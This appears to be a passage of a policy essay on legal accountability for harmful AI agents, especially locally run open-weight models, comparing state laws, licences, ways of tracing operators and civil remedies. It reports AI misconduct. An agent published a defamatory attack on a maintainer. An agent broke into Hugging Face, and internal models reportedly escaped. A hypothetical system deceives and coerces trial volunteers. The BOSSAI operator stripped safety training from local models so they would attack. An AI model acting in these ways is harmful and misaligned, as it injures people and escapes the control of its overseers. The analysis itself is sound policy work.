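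Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, it would have required developers and deployers of certain systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, and businesses objected to its requirements for risk management and impact assessments. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

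The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to a deployer "doing business in Colorado" whose system materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system and keep records for three years. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain it within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. An agent that sells goods it does not have makes no such decisions. The law could apply if the agent offered loans, but a deployer trading under a false name would be unlikely to give the required notice.

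The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is broader on paper because it applies to anyone who deploys an AI system in the state. But it mainly prohibits private deployers from using AI with particular bad intentions, such as to encourage suicide or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children. The Act does not list defrauding customers among these, and this deployer did not intend to do so.

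| | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | Texas act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a deployer | Anyone using AI under their own authority, except for personal non-professional use | A person doing business in Colorado | Anyone who deploys AI in Texas |
| Conduct mainly covered | High-risk uses and a few banned practices | Important decisions about people | Listed harms that the deployer intends |
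| Who enforces it | Public authorities | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Invented case | Possibly covered by the ban on manipulation | Not covered | Not covered |

Businesses complain that they bear the cost of such laws. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*) objected that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs and asked for at least 12 more months. Colorado also does not exempt small organisations, whereas California's rules on automated decisions exempt many of them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A two-person letting agency that scores tenants with AI will have to post notices and keep records, while a person running an agent under false names will have no new duties.

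The comparison is a little unfair to Colorado, because its legislators were trying to help people refused a job or a flat by a computer, not to catch fraudsters. But it weakens the claim that laws on use can adequately replace laws on models. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which would exclude an unintended fraud even if the law covered it. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

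Colorado also adopted a version of the open-source advocates' rule on responsibility. When someone sues over discrimination by a covered system, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. The Texas act likewise protects a developer when someone else uses its system for a prohibited purpose. Neither law gives the victims in the invented case anyone new to claim compensation from.

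### Terms in model licences

Some developers try to regulate use themselves, through the licence that comes with the weights. Meta's licences for its Llama models include an acceptable-use policy that forbids breaking the law and intentionally deceiving people, including by fraud. In 2022 BigScience, the research project behind the open-weight model BLOOM, wrote a licence that restricts use and requires anyone who passes on the model to pass on the restrictions too. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have released many of their models under the MIT and Apache licences, which allow almost any use, so a person who wants to avoid restrictions can choose one of those models instead.

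Meta's wording about intentional deception has the same weakness as the criminal law. Its general ban on unlawful activity might apply to this deployer, but Meta's remedies would be weak. Meta could end the licence and demand that the deployer delete the model, but it could not disable the copy. It could sue for breach of contract, but it has lost little or nothing, and the victims are not parties to the licence. A claim for copyright infringement might be stronger, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them.

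There is little record of enforcement. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used a Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's policy prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but Reuters noted that the company had limited ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. The researchers had published papers about the tool under their own names, and a developer would have even less chance of enforcing its terms against someone who had not identified themselves.

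Licence terms may protect developers more than they restrain deployers. Under a law like Colorado's, a developer that forbids discriminatory uses in its licence has good evidence that it never intended them.

Contract terms are easier to enforce when the company that writes them also controls a service. The appeals court in the Perplexity case pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access to its shop through its terms for users. If a seller's agent breaks those terms, Amazon can close the account the same day, although the seller may open another under a different name.

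## Can investigators find the person behind a locally run agent?

Amazon can close an account without knowing who owns it, but a court needs an identified defendant. Investigators sometimes find the person behind an agent, and in the best-documented cases they did so through accounts, accomplices and careless mistakes, with little help from the model itself. Running a model at home therefore removes one useful source of evidence but leaves most of the others.

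### From a victim to a person

An agent that sells goods or sends emails has to connect to other people's computers, and each connection comes from a network address. In the invented case, the marketplace would probably have a list of the addresses its seller signed in from. An internet provider can often match such an address to a subscriber if it still has its records for that date. If the deployer rents a server and routes the agent's traffic through it, investigators must first ask the server company who its customer is. A company abroad may answer only after a formal request between governments, which can take months, and by then it may have deleted the records. Even a subscriber's name doesn't prove who ran the agent, because a whole household may share one connection.

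Investigators can also look for the person through the agent's accounts. People who open an email or marketplace account usually leave a phone number, a recovery address or a device identifier. The more false names an agent uses, the more likely it is to reuse one of these details, so the scale that makes it profitable may also make it easier to trace.

Payments are probably the best lead in a fraud. Banks and payment companies generally have to check who their customers are. A deployer can get around the check with somebody else's documents, but the money still has to reach a person who can spend it. Investigators don't have this lead when an agent ruins someone's reputation and no money changes hands.

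Once these leads identify a suspect, a search of the suspect's devices may produce proof. A computer that holds the weights, the agent's instructions and a log of its actions can show who ran the agent and what that person asked it to do. The instructions may be the most important evidence for a fraud charge, which depends on what the deployer intended.

### What a provider's records add

When an agent uses a hosted model, the provider may have the customer's name, payment card and sign-in addresses, and a record of what the customer asked and what the model did. Investigators may be able to use these records to connect the agent's actions to an account and the account to a person.

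A provider can also search its records for harm that nobody has reported. For example, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found two break-ins that the victims had missed. Nobody can do a review like that across thousands of home computers.

But a provider has to look for harmful activity to notice it. CNA's *AI代理失控發動網攻 路透：OpenAI逾1週後才察覺* (2026), a Taiwanese news agency's summary of reporting by Reuters, says that OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face. By then the threat was under control and somebody had told the FBI. If one of the world's best-equipped AI companies can miss a break-in by its own agent for a week, a hosted provider may well miss a small fraud by one customer among millions.

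| Evidence | Agent using a hosted model | Agent using a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in records at the marketplace or email service | Available | Available |
| Trail of the agent's earnings | Available | Available |
| Payment for the model | With the provider | None, unless the deployer rents computing power |
| The deployer's instructions | With the provider, for as long as it keeps them | On the deployer's own disk, if anywhere |
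| Early warning of misuse | Possible | Only from victims, banks and online services |

The fourth row matters most because police can read a home agent's record only after they have found the computer. The record may be as full as a hosted agent's, and it can help convict the deployer unless they have already deleted it, but it normally can't help police identify them.

### BOSSAI

One operator left such a record exposed on the public internet. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November 2026 by the research unit of a cybersecurity company, describes a hacking operation that one person in Taiwan ran with 12 agents. It targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, from banks and universities to the armed forces and ambulance services. The agents broke in or took data at roughly ten of them, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI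 AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The stolen data included records of emergency calls from seven districts of Taipei.

The operator would have preferred commercial models. They helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anyone, and some Chinese models warned the operator about the law. The attacking agents therefore ran almost entirely on local models with their safety training removed. These were less capable, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. One reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. The operator had also told the agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their task.

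So refusals by commercial models did some good, at least given the local models this operator could run in 2026. They didn't prevent the thefts, and better open-weight models would presumably narrow the gap with commercial ones.

Running the models locally did not hide the operator either. Acronis found more than 90,000 files on the attack platform, which it had first taken for a badly configured development server. The files included the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and the victims' data. From these the researchers concluded, with high confidence, that the attacker was a single person in Hualien City, Taiwan.

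The Taiwanese police investigation seems to have started in September, when a bereaved family argued furiously over a funeral with an unlicensed undertaker surnamed Su. He had been telling families that the authorities had sent him. Officers came, searched Su and arrested him over a drug cartridge, according to 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster. Investigators then wanted to know how he heard about deaths so quickly.

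報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) gives the police account of the trace. A joint team checked abnormal connections to the emergency systems against network traces and other digital evidence, which led to three men with technical backgrounds, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li, and a fourth man who had sold Su radios for listening to the fire service. Police arrested the four in mid-November, a little over two months after arresting Su.

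Taiwan's Investigation Bureau links the three men to BOSSAI by name. *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制* (張, 2026) reports the bureau's allegation that they ran the system through rented servers abroad from April 2026 and sold undertakers what they took. A court ordered Chang and Lin held in custody and released Li on bail of 137,000 Taiwan dollars. Su is also in custody, so the "two detentions" in many reports refer to the alleged hackers. None of them had been convicted when the arrests became public.

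One of the three is probably the operator whom Acronis described, though this has not been established. The name of the system matches, and investigators searched at least one home in Hualien. But the authorities have not said which suspect, if any, ran the agents. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) adds that the Acronis findings do not prove that the three took part in every attack. If there was only one operator, the other two may have found customers or done other work, but that is a guess.

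The police account does not mention Acronis, whose study came out days before the arrests. If the two investigations were separate, people found this operation twice in one autumn, once through an exposed server and once through a customer who picked a fight. Neither discovery required records from a model developer. But the person in the invented case has no customer like Su and might have no server to expose.

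An earlier Taiwanese case is a useful comparison because the official account describes an ordinary hacker and mentions no agents. 法務部調查局's *調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (2025), a press release from the Investigation Bureau, says that a man surnamed Pan spent more than four years stealing the same kind of data for undertakers. Taiwan News reports that he was 30 and that the thefts extended to 21 cities and counties. The bureau received a tip-off about odd behaviour in Kaohsiung's dispatch system in August 2024, and officers searched Pan's home in March 2025.

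Investigators took about seven months to trace Pan and two to trace the BOSSAI suspects. Two cases are too few to show that agents make people easier to find. In both, though, the crime went on for longer before anyone had a lead than it then took to follow the lead to a suspect. In Pan's case, it went on for several times as long.

### MJ Rathbun

In the best-known case of an agent harming someone, apparently without being asked to, the person running the agent was never named. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character.

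Shambaugh tried to work out who was behind the agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, sets out the agent's public activity on the software site GitHub. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was doing the work, but very little evidence of whose software it was. A person's working hours can reveal their time zone, but when Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity, the pattern seemed to reflect the habits of the American users it was answering. The agent's comments didn't help either, since it claimed both to have an operator and to have deployed itself.

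The operator then came forward but stayed anonymous. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement. The operator described the agent as a social experiment meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

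The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Apologizing anonymously carries little risk, and Shambaugh could not sue the operator without first identifying them.

No one could check the story either. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%. In a defamation suit, which of these happened could determine whether the defendant was careless or malicious. The evidence that would show which one happened is in the operator's logs.

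Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", which is probably too strong. GitHub would normally have sign-in records for the account. In the United States, someone who sues an unknown person for defamation can ask a court to order a website to identify that person, although many courts first require evidence that the claim has some substance. Shambaugh had also found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The case shows how little a victim can discover alone, but Shambaugh's posts describe no police investigation or lawsuit that would show what police or a court could have discovered.

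The case is also better evidence about anonymity than about open weights. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Each company may still have had part of the record, and a court could in principle have combined the parts. If the operator had run one open-weight model on a home computer, no model provider would have had any record, but GitHub would have had the same records.

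### United States v. Anderegg

A Wisconsin prosecution, though it did not involve an agent, shows how someone who runs a model locally can be identified when he shares its output. In May 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accuse of using Stable Diffusion, an image model with published weights, to make thousands of obscene images of children. According to the Justice Department, Anderegg sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy through Instagram. Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police, and investigators then searched Anderegg's devices.

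The images were made at home and came to light only when they were sent through a large company's service, partly because American law requires online services to report apparent sexual abuse of children when they learn of it. Marketplaces and email services have no equally general duty to report suspected fraud by their users, so the kind of trace that worked here might never begin in the invented case.

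In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, citing a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge allowed the other charges to proceed, which were for producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal. The constitutional protection applies only to obscenity, so it would not help a fraudster. But the only charge dismissed was for possession at home, which is also the conduct police are least able to detect.

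### Do open models make attacks harder to attribute?

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products.

One of Lee's examples is an attack on the Taiwanese government in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that analysed the attack, could not determine which model the agents used.

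Taiwan's digital ministry apparently managed without that information. It began issuing alerts on 20 July and announced on 13 August that it had established the source, methods and scope of the attacks, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. The ministry blamed overseas hackers but did not disclose where they were. "Source" may mean a country or a group of servers rather than a named person. Even so, failing to identify the model does not rule out identifying the attacker.

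Lee also describes a Chinese contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and the US Justice Department seized its internet domains in August 2026. People had built its main scanning tool years before anyone gave such work to AI agents. The department could name the company behind the group and its government clients, so the larger obstacle was that the hackers worked for a state that protects them, which better records from AI companies would not have changed.

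The argument is stronger for detecting attacks. A provider that reports misuse can start an investigation that no victim would have started, as Anthropic's discovery of two unnoticed break-ins suggests. Police don't get that warning if the provider doesn't report misuse, and they can't get it if there is no provider. But this has little to do with China. An American open-weight model on a home computer sends its developer no more information than a Chinese one does, and a Chinese company that hosts its model could start reporting crimes.

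Lee is mainly concerned with hackers who work for a foreign government. The person in the hypothetical case, however, may well live near a police station, and officers could make an arrest the same day if they knew the person's name.

### How often the police find anyone

Police identify a suspect in very few cases of online crime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, but the FBI does not publish a figure for the convictions that resulted. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that there were about three arrests for every 1,000 reported incidents. It thought the true figure might be nearer to one in 2,000 if unreported crimes were included. At the time, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes.

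The estimate is rough and relied on complaints from 2016, when the FBI centre received fewer than 300,000. Complaints had nearly tripled by 2024, so arrests would have had to rise by the same proportion to keep the ratio of arrests to complaints the same.

The deterrence calculation for the invented case used a 5% chance that investigators would identify the deployer. If that chance is 0.3%, the deployer's expected payment falls from $500 to $30, so they have even less reason to spend $10,000 on supervision.

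That may be too pessimistic, because the 0.3% is a rate per incident and one offender can cause many incidents. If an agent cheated 250 people who complained, and each complaint had an independent 0.3% chance of leading to the deployer, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.997^250, or about 53%. The real chance would probably be lower, because the complaints would involve the same few accounts and servers, and whatever stopped the first investigator would probably stop the rest. Someone would also have to realise that the complaints were connected, which is difficult when the seller has a different name in each.

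The real figure for a deployer like this one presumably lies between 0.3% and 53%. The invented 5% is within that range, but the range is too wide to give it much support. Third Way's estimate covers every kind of online crime, including attacks from countries that never extradite anyone, and a deployer in the victims' own country should be easier to reach.

### Which deployers get caught

The known cases are unrepresentative because deployers who make mistakes are much more likely to be found. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 careless people and 100 careful ones run harmful agents, and that investigators find 40% of the careless and 2% of the careful. They would find 42 deployers, 40 of them careless. Someone who studied only those 42 might conclude that people who run harmful agents nearly always make mistakes that expose them, even though investigators had missed 158 of the 200.

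BOSSAI fits this pattern. Its operator left the entire history of the operation on an exposed server, and one of its alleged customers drew attention to himself by lying to grieving families. An equally large operation with a secured server and customers who drew less attention might still be running. Anderegg, if the allegations are true, sent the evidence through a service that was required to report it.

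The sample is also skewed because hosted providers can detect misuse and often publish what they find, whereas locally run agents become known only when a victim, a researcher or the police happen to find them. A count of known incidents could therefore make hosted models look more dangerous than open-weight ones.

The person in the invented case might still be caught. The case describes someone careless, who gave an agent a payment account and then seldom looked at it. They may also have used a real phone number for one of the accounts or had the earnings sent to their own bank, mistakes that professional criminals take more trouble to avoid. The false names would protect this deployer until someone had reason to look behind them, but perhaps not for long once an investigator asked the payment company where the money went.

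## What can the law do about harm that appears late or cannot be undone?

The payment company in the invented case can help only when asked, and nobody asks until day 250. By then it may have deleted some of its records, and the deployer may have moved away. Another agent might take so little from each victim that nobody ever asks. A third might hurt people without doing anything unlawful, or do damage that no payment could repair. Courts and legislatures have faced similar problems, mostly with drugs, chemicals and bank cards, but many of their solutions depend on finding someone who can pay.

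### A fraud that runs until somebody notices

Losses grow with delay in the invented case because the agent has no stopping point. If the same person had told it to stop once it had made $40,000, the fraud would have ended after five days at $8,000 a day. The table compares the two agents, assuming that victims lose a dollar for every dollar the agent makes, that someone discovers each fraud on day 250, and that online services keep sign-in records for 90 days.

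| | No limit | Stops at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the fraud | 250 days | 5 days |
| Loss if the fraud happens | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Expected loss at the start (10% chance of fraud) | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of the loss that the deployer could repay | 5% | All of it |
| Cost of one more day's delay | $8,000 | Nothing |
| Sign-in records left on day 250 | The last 90 days | None |

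If the frauds stayed hidden for two years, the unlimited agent would cost its victims $5.84 million and the capped one still only $40,000.

As the last row of the table shows, the unlimited agent is still at work on day 250 and so has left fresh records, while the capped agent has left none for months. A cap may therefore make the deployer harder to find, though it leaves far smaller losses to recover. Even the unlimited agent's surviving records would cover only the last $720,000 of losses, so earlier victims would need other proof.

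Capping an agent's earnings also limits harm only imperfectly. An agent capped at $40,000 could earn that amount by ruining a competitor worth $400,000, and 50 people with capped agents could together do $2 million of damage. The law gives the deployer very little reason to set a cap anyway. If the deployer had a 5% chance of being identified, a cap would reduce their expected damages from $500 to $200, but they would give up everything the agent might earn beyond the limit.

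### Deadlines for suing

Most legal claims have a deadline, partly because defendants lose evidence over time. When harm is hidden, legislatures often count the time from when the victim discovers it. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, a hacking victim has two years to sue from the date of the act or "the date of the discovery of the damage".

But the time limit for suing can start when a victim discovers the damage, even if she doesn't yet know who did it. In *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), a case before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, Chantay Sewell found in August 2011 that somebody had changed her email password. The same thing happened to her Facebook account the following February. She first sued her former boyfriend's wife and several unnamed people, and settled with the wife. In January 2014 she sued the former boyfriend. The court allowed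 the Facebook claim but held that the email claim was five months late, because the time limit had started when she found herself locked out.

The judges acknowledged that this could have "troubling consequences", because identifying a hacker might well take more than two years. A victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" in the meantime, but in that court the victim must still learn the hacker's real name before the deadline.

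If the agent in the invented case had hacked its victims, those who discovered the damage on day 250 would have until about day 980 to sue. But if sign-in records are kept for 90 days, as assumed, the last of them would disappear around day 340. A legislature could delay the start of the filing period until the victim identifies the culprit, but this would help very few people unless someone also preserved the evidence.

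### A drug with 200 makers

Sometimes victims know what harmed them but cannot tell who made it. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980, concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that companies sold from 1941 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, after a delay of at least 10 or 12 years. Judith Sindell knew that her mother had taken DES, but not which company had made it. About 200 companies had produced the drug, all using the same formula.

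A plaintiff must normally prove that the defendant caused the injury. The court had made an exception in 1948 for a man who was shot in the eye when two hunters fired carelessly in his direction. Each hunter had to pay unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. But one of the two had certainly fired the shot, whereas possibly none of the five drug companies in Sindell's appeal had caused her injury.

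The court created a new rule by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it could not have made the drug her mother took. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the DES. If so, there was only a 10% chance that the real maker was missing from the case. Over many lawsuits, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

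Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay for an injury it had probably played no part in. He also accused the majority of choosing defendants for their wealth. The majority had indeed argued that manufacturers could bear the cost better than patients, and that negligent companies should pay rather than an innocent victim.

Market-share liability would not work against people who run agents at home. Nobody has a list of them or knows their market shares, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Market-share liability is slightly more plausible against developers. If victims could prove that an open-weight model had caused a $2 million loss but could not prove which one, three developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads might pay $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000.

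But every DES maker had sold the same drug, while AI models differ and people other than their developers alter them. A court would also first have to find that each developer had acted wrongfully by publishing its model, which would in practice be a rule on development.

### Old waste and compensation funds

Superfund, a 1980 US law, can make companies pay to clean up toxic waste they dumped decades earlier, even if the dumping was careful and legal at the time. It also applies to the current owner of the land and to some of the firms that transported the waste. The government can demand the whole cost from any one of them if there is no sensible way to divide the damage. The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws but leaves more room for retroactive civil liability like this.

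A law like Superfund could make people pay for harm by agents even if nobody had thought to prohibit it. It would do little for the victims in the invented case, because Superfund relies heavily on contaminated land staying where it is and usually having an owner, and an agent leaves nothing comparable behind. Retroactive liability is also a weak deterrent, since people take precautions against it only if they expect it.

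Superfund's other half, a trust fund, may be more useful. The government can draw on it when no responsible party can pay, and Congress has financed it partly through taxes on the oil and chemical industries. A similar fund could compensate victims of AI agents even if no one found the deployer, provided that the victims could prove their losses and show that an agent was involved.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses such no-fault schemes for AI and warns that state support may end up "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". It considers the model of nuclear insurance, in which private insurers pay first, a national fund covers what remains, and cooperation between governments is the final guarantee. A fund would repair some of the damage in the invented case, but it would not make the deployer more careful, because somebody else would pay the whole bill.

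### Losses too small to sue over

In 2010 a court halted a scheme that had put more than $10 million of false charges on people's credit and debit cards. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and most people either did not notice or did not dispute them, according to the FTC, which brought the case. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* reports that cardholders contested only 78,724 charges on 1.35 million cards, so about 94% went unchallenged. The scheme was four years old when the court halted it, according to Finextra's *Fraudsters pocket 10 million in four year micro payment scam*.

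The average charge was about $7. At that rate, the agent in the invented case would need around 285,000 victims to take $2 million. To find and bill so many people, the card thieves used more than 100 merchant accounts and at least 14 recruits, who set up dummy companies. An agent could do much of the paperwork more cheaply.

The usual remedy for small losses is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint and the lawyers take their fee from the award. Sindell sued this way, and asked for free clinics for the other daughters. But lawyers need a defendant who can pay a large enough award. This deployer's $100,000, divided among 285,000 people, would come to 35 cents each before legal fees. Courts may also refuse to combine claims that differ too much, and an agent can easily tell every customer something different.

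A public agency has more options. The FTC did not need a cardholder to start the case, and it sued 16 sham companies together with "one or more persons who are unknown to the agency". The court froze the companies' assets while the culprits were still unidentified. An agency could ask a court to freeze an AI agent's payment accounts in the same way, but it could recover only what the deployer had not yet withdrawn. It would also have to notice that thousands of small charges were connected.

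### Harm without an unlawful step

Even a rich deployer with a known address would be hard to sue if the agent had broken no law. For example, a maximizing agent might respond to a local shortage of baby formula by buying every tin within 50 miles and reselling them at three times the price. Many American states restrict price increases during emergencies, but at other times the agent may have done nothing illegal, even though parents cannot feed their babies. An agent might also report a rival's every genuine but trivial breach of a marketplace's rules until the marketplace suspends the rival's shop.

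The law sometimes punishes a pattern of acts that are each lawful alone. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and a customer who splits a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report commits a crime. Stalking laws also cover repeated phone calls and visits that would be innocent on their own. But both offences depend on the person's state of mind. Under a similar law, the parents would have to show that the deployer wanted to corner the market in formula, when the deployer may not even have known that the agent was buying it.

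A rule that limits quantities avoids the question of intent. Ticket sellers limit how many seats one customer may buy, and since 2016 a federal law has banned software that gets around those limits. The FTC can enforce it without proving that the buyer meant to keep others from getting tickets. But legislators passed that law only after years of complaints, and it covers a single product whose sellers already counted each customer's purchases. Writing such a law for every shortage that an AI agent might exploit would be much harder.

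The agent's goal also matters. With a target of $500, it might have bought a few dozen tins and left the rest.

### Punitive damages for disasters that nearly happened

Damages cannot restore a life or make stolen medical records private again. A court can order a deployer to stop an agent, but the order is useless if the agent has moved to rented servers that the deployer cannot find or shut down. Days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But if an agent that someone was running at home escaped, that person might never come forward.

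In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Companies would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

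AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on an AI safety podcast, gives the example of a company that asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But before the trial, the company could not have been confident that a system willing to deceive and coerce people would cause only this much harm.

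Suppose the system also had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. That is one expected death, or $10 million at the rough value American regulators put on a life. If the chance of a smaller accident like the drug trial was 10%, a court could add $100 million to the damages for that accident. The company would then expect to pay 10% of $100 million, which equals the $10 million of catastrophic risk it had created.

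Weil would set punitive damages higher the more that precautions against deceiving volunteers would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. If those precautions would have made no difference to that risk, there is little point in using this case to discourage it.

The method fails when the risk is very large. In one of Weil's examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion. If the smaller accident again had a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $810 billion. Weil says insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, and he accepts that some risks would produce awards too big to collect.

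American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far such damages may exceed the victim's actual loss. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to drop the recklessness requirement on their own. Economists made a strong case for dropping it decades ago, without success. State legislatures could remove it, but the constitutional limits would remain.

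Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the proposal would work even then. Smaller harms that reliably signal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and different courts would make very different estimates of that risk. A company facing such unpredictable awards might spend its money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil replies that juries' estimates can be quite inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

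Companies might also fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits but not the catastrophic ones. In a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and relies on the adjustment for related harms to prevent it. This solution depends heavily on the number a court would find hardest to estimate.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, seeing it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His strongest argument is that nobody yet knows how to build a safe system, so a regulator would not know which precautions to require.

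The proposal would do almost nothing about the deployer in the invented case, who could not pay the judgment even before another $100 million was added. Weil would let victims sue the developer, the person who modified the model and the deployer, if each had done something abnormally dangerous or careless. He would also require insurance, which he still supported in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February. The premium for covering what strangers might do with a published model would affect whether the developer released the weights.

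Trout would make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, before any harm occurs. The fee would be based on risk estimates from a survey of experts. Regulators would not need to wait for a smaller accident, but the fee would apply only above a computing threshold, so most models that run at home would be exempt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a similarly narrow duty that would require a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes. It warns that stopping AI development because nobody would sell the insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory".

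The table compares the various remedies by whom they need to find and who has to pay.

| Remedy | Does someone have to identify the culprit? | Who has to be able to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline that starts at discovery | Yes, before the deadline | The culprit |
| Market-share liability | No, but the victim must sue makers who together had a substantial share of the market | Those makers |
| Retroactive liability for waste | No, if the land has a known owner | The owner or another liable firm |
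| Class action | Yes | The defendant |
| Freezing of accounts by an agency | No, if the agency can find the accounts | Nobody, but money must remain in the accounts |
| Weil's punitive damages | Yes, or at least a liable developer | The defendant, for far more than the actual loss |
| Compensation fund | No | Taxpayers or whichever industry finances the fund |

### Acting before the evidence arrives

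Legislators who act early may impose useless rules that are hard to repeal. If they wait for solid evidence, people may suffer harm that the rules would have prevented. There is a good case for waiting with ordinary fraud, because the victims lose money, which can in principle be repaid, and legislators can study the first few cases before deciding what to require.

The balance changes when a decision cannot be reversed. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it cannot recall the model once it is published, and products built on the model may keep its faults.

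Judging each release by how much risk it adds to what already exists can also hide how much the total risk is growing. If ten successive models each add a 0.5% chance of some disaster, each one may look acceptable, but together they create a risk of nearly 5%.

Waiting to publish a model can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who might have benefited from it this year may not be alive next year. This is a good reason to delay only models that might cause deaths or other permanent damage.

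Legislators can at least make an early rule temporary. Trout recommends an expiry date for the indemnity scheme, like those Congress has used for its nuclear and terrorism insurance programmes. If the danger turned out to be small, the rule would lapse unless someone made a case for renewing it.

Waiting for a warning is riskier when agents run on home computers than when a company hosts them. Anthropic, which hosts its models, reviewed its own tests after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. If an agent on a home computer nearly caused a disaster, its owner might be the only person who could find out, and owners seldom check.

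## Could rules on use be strengthened to reach these agents?

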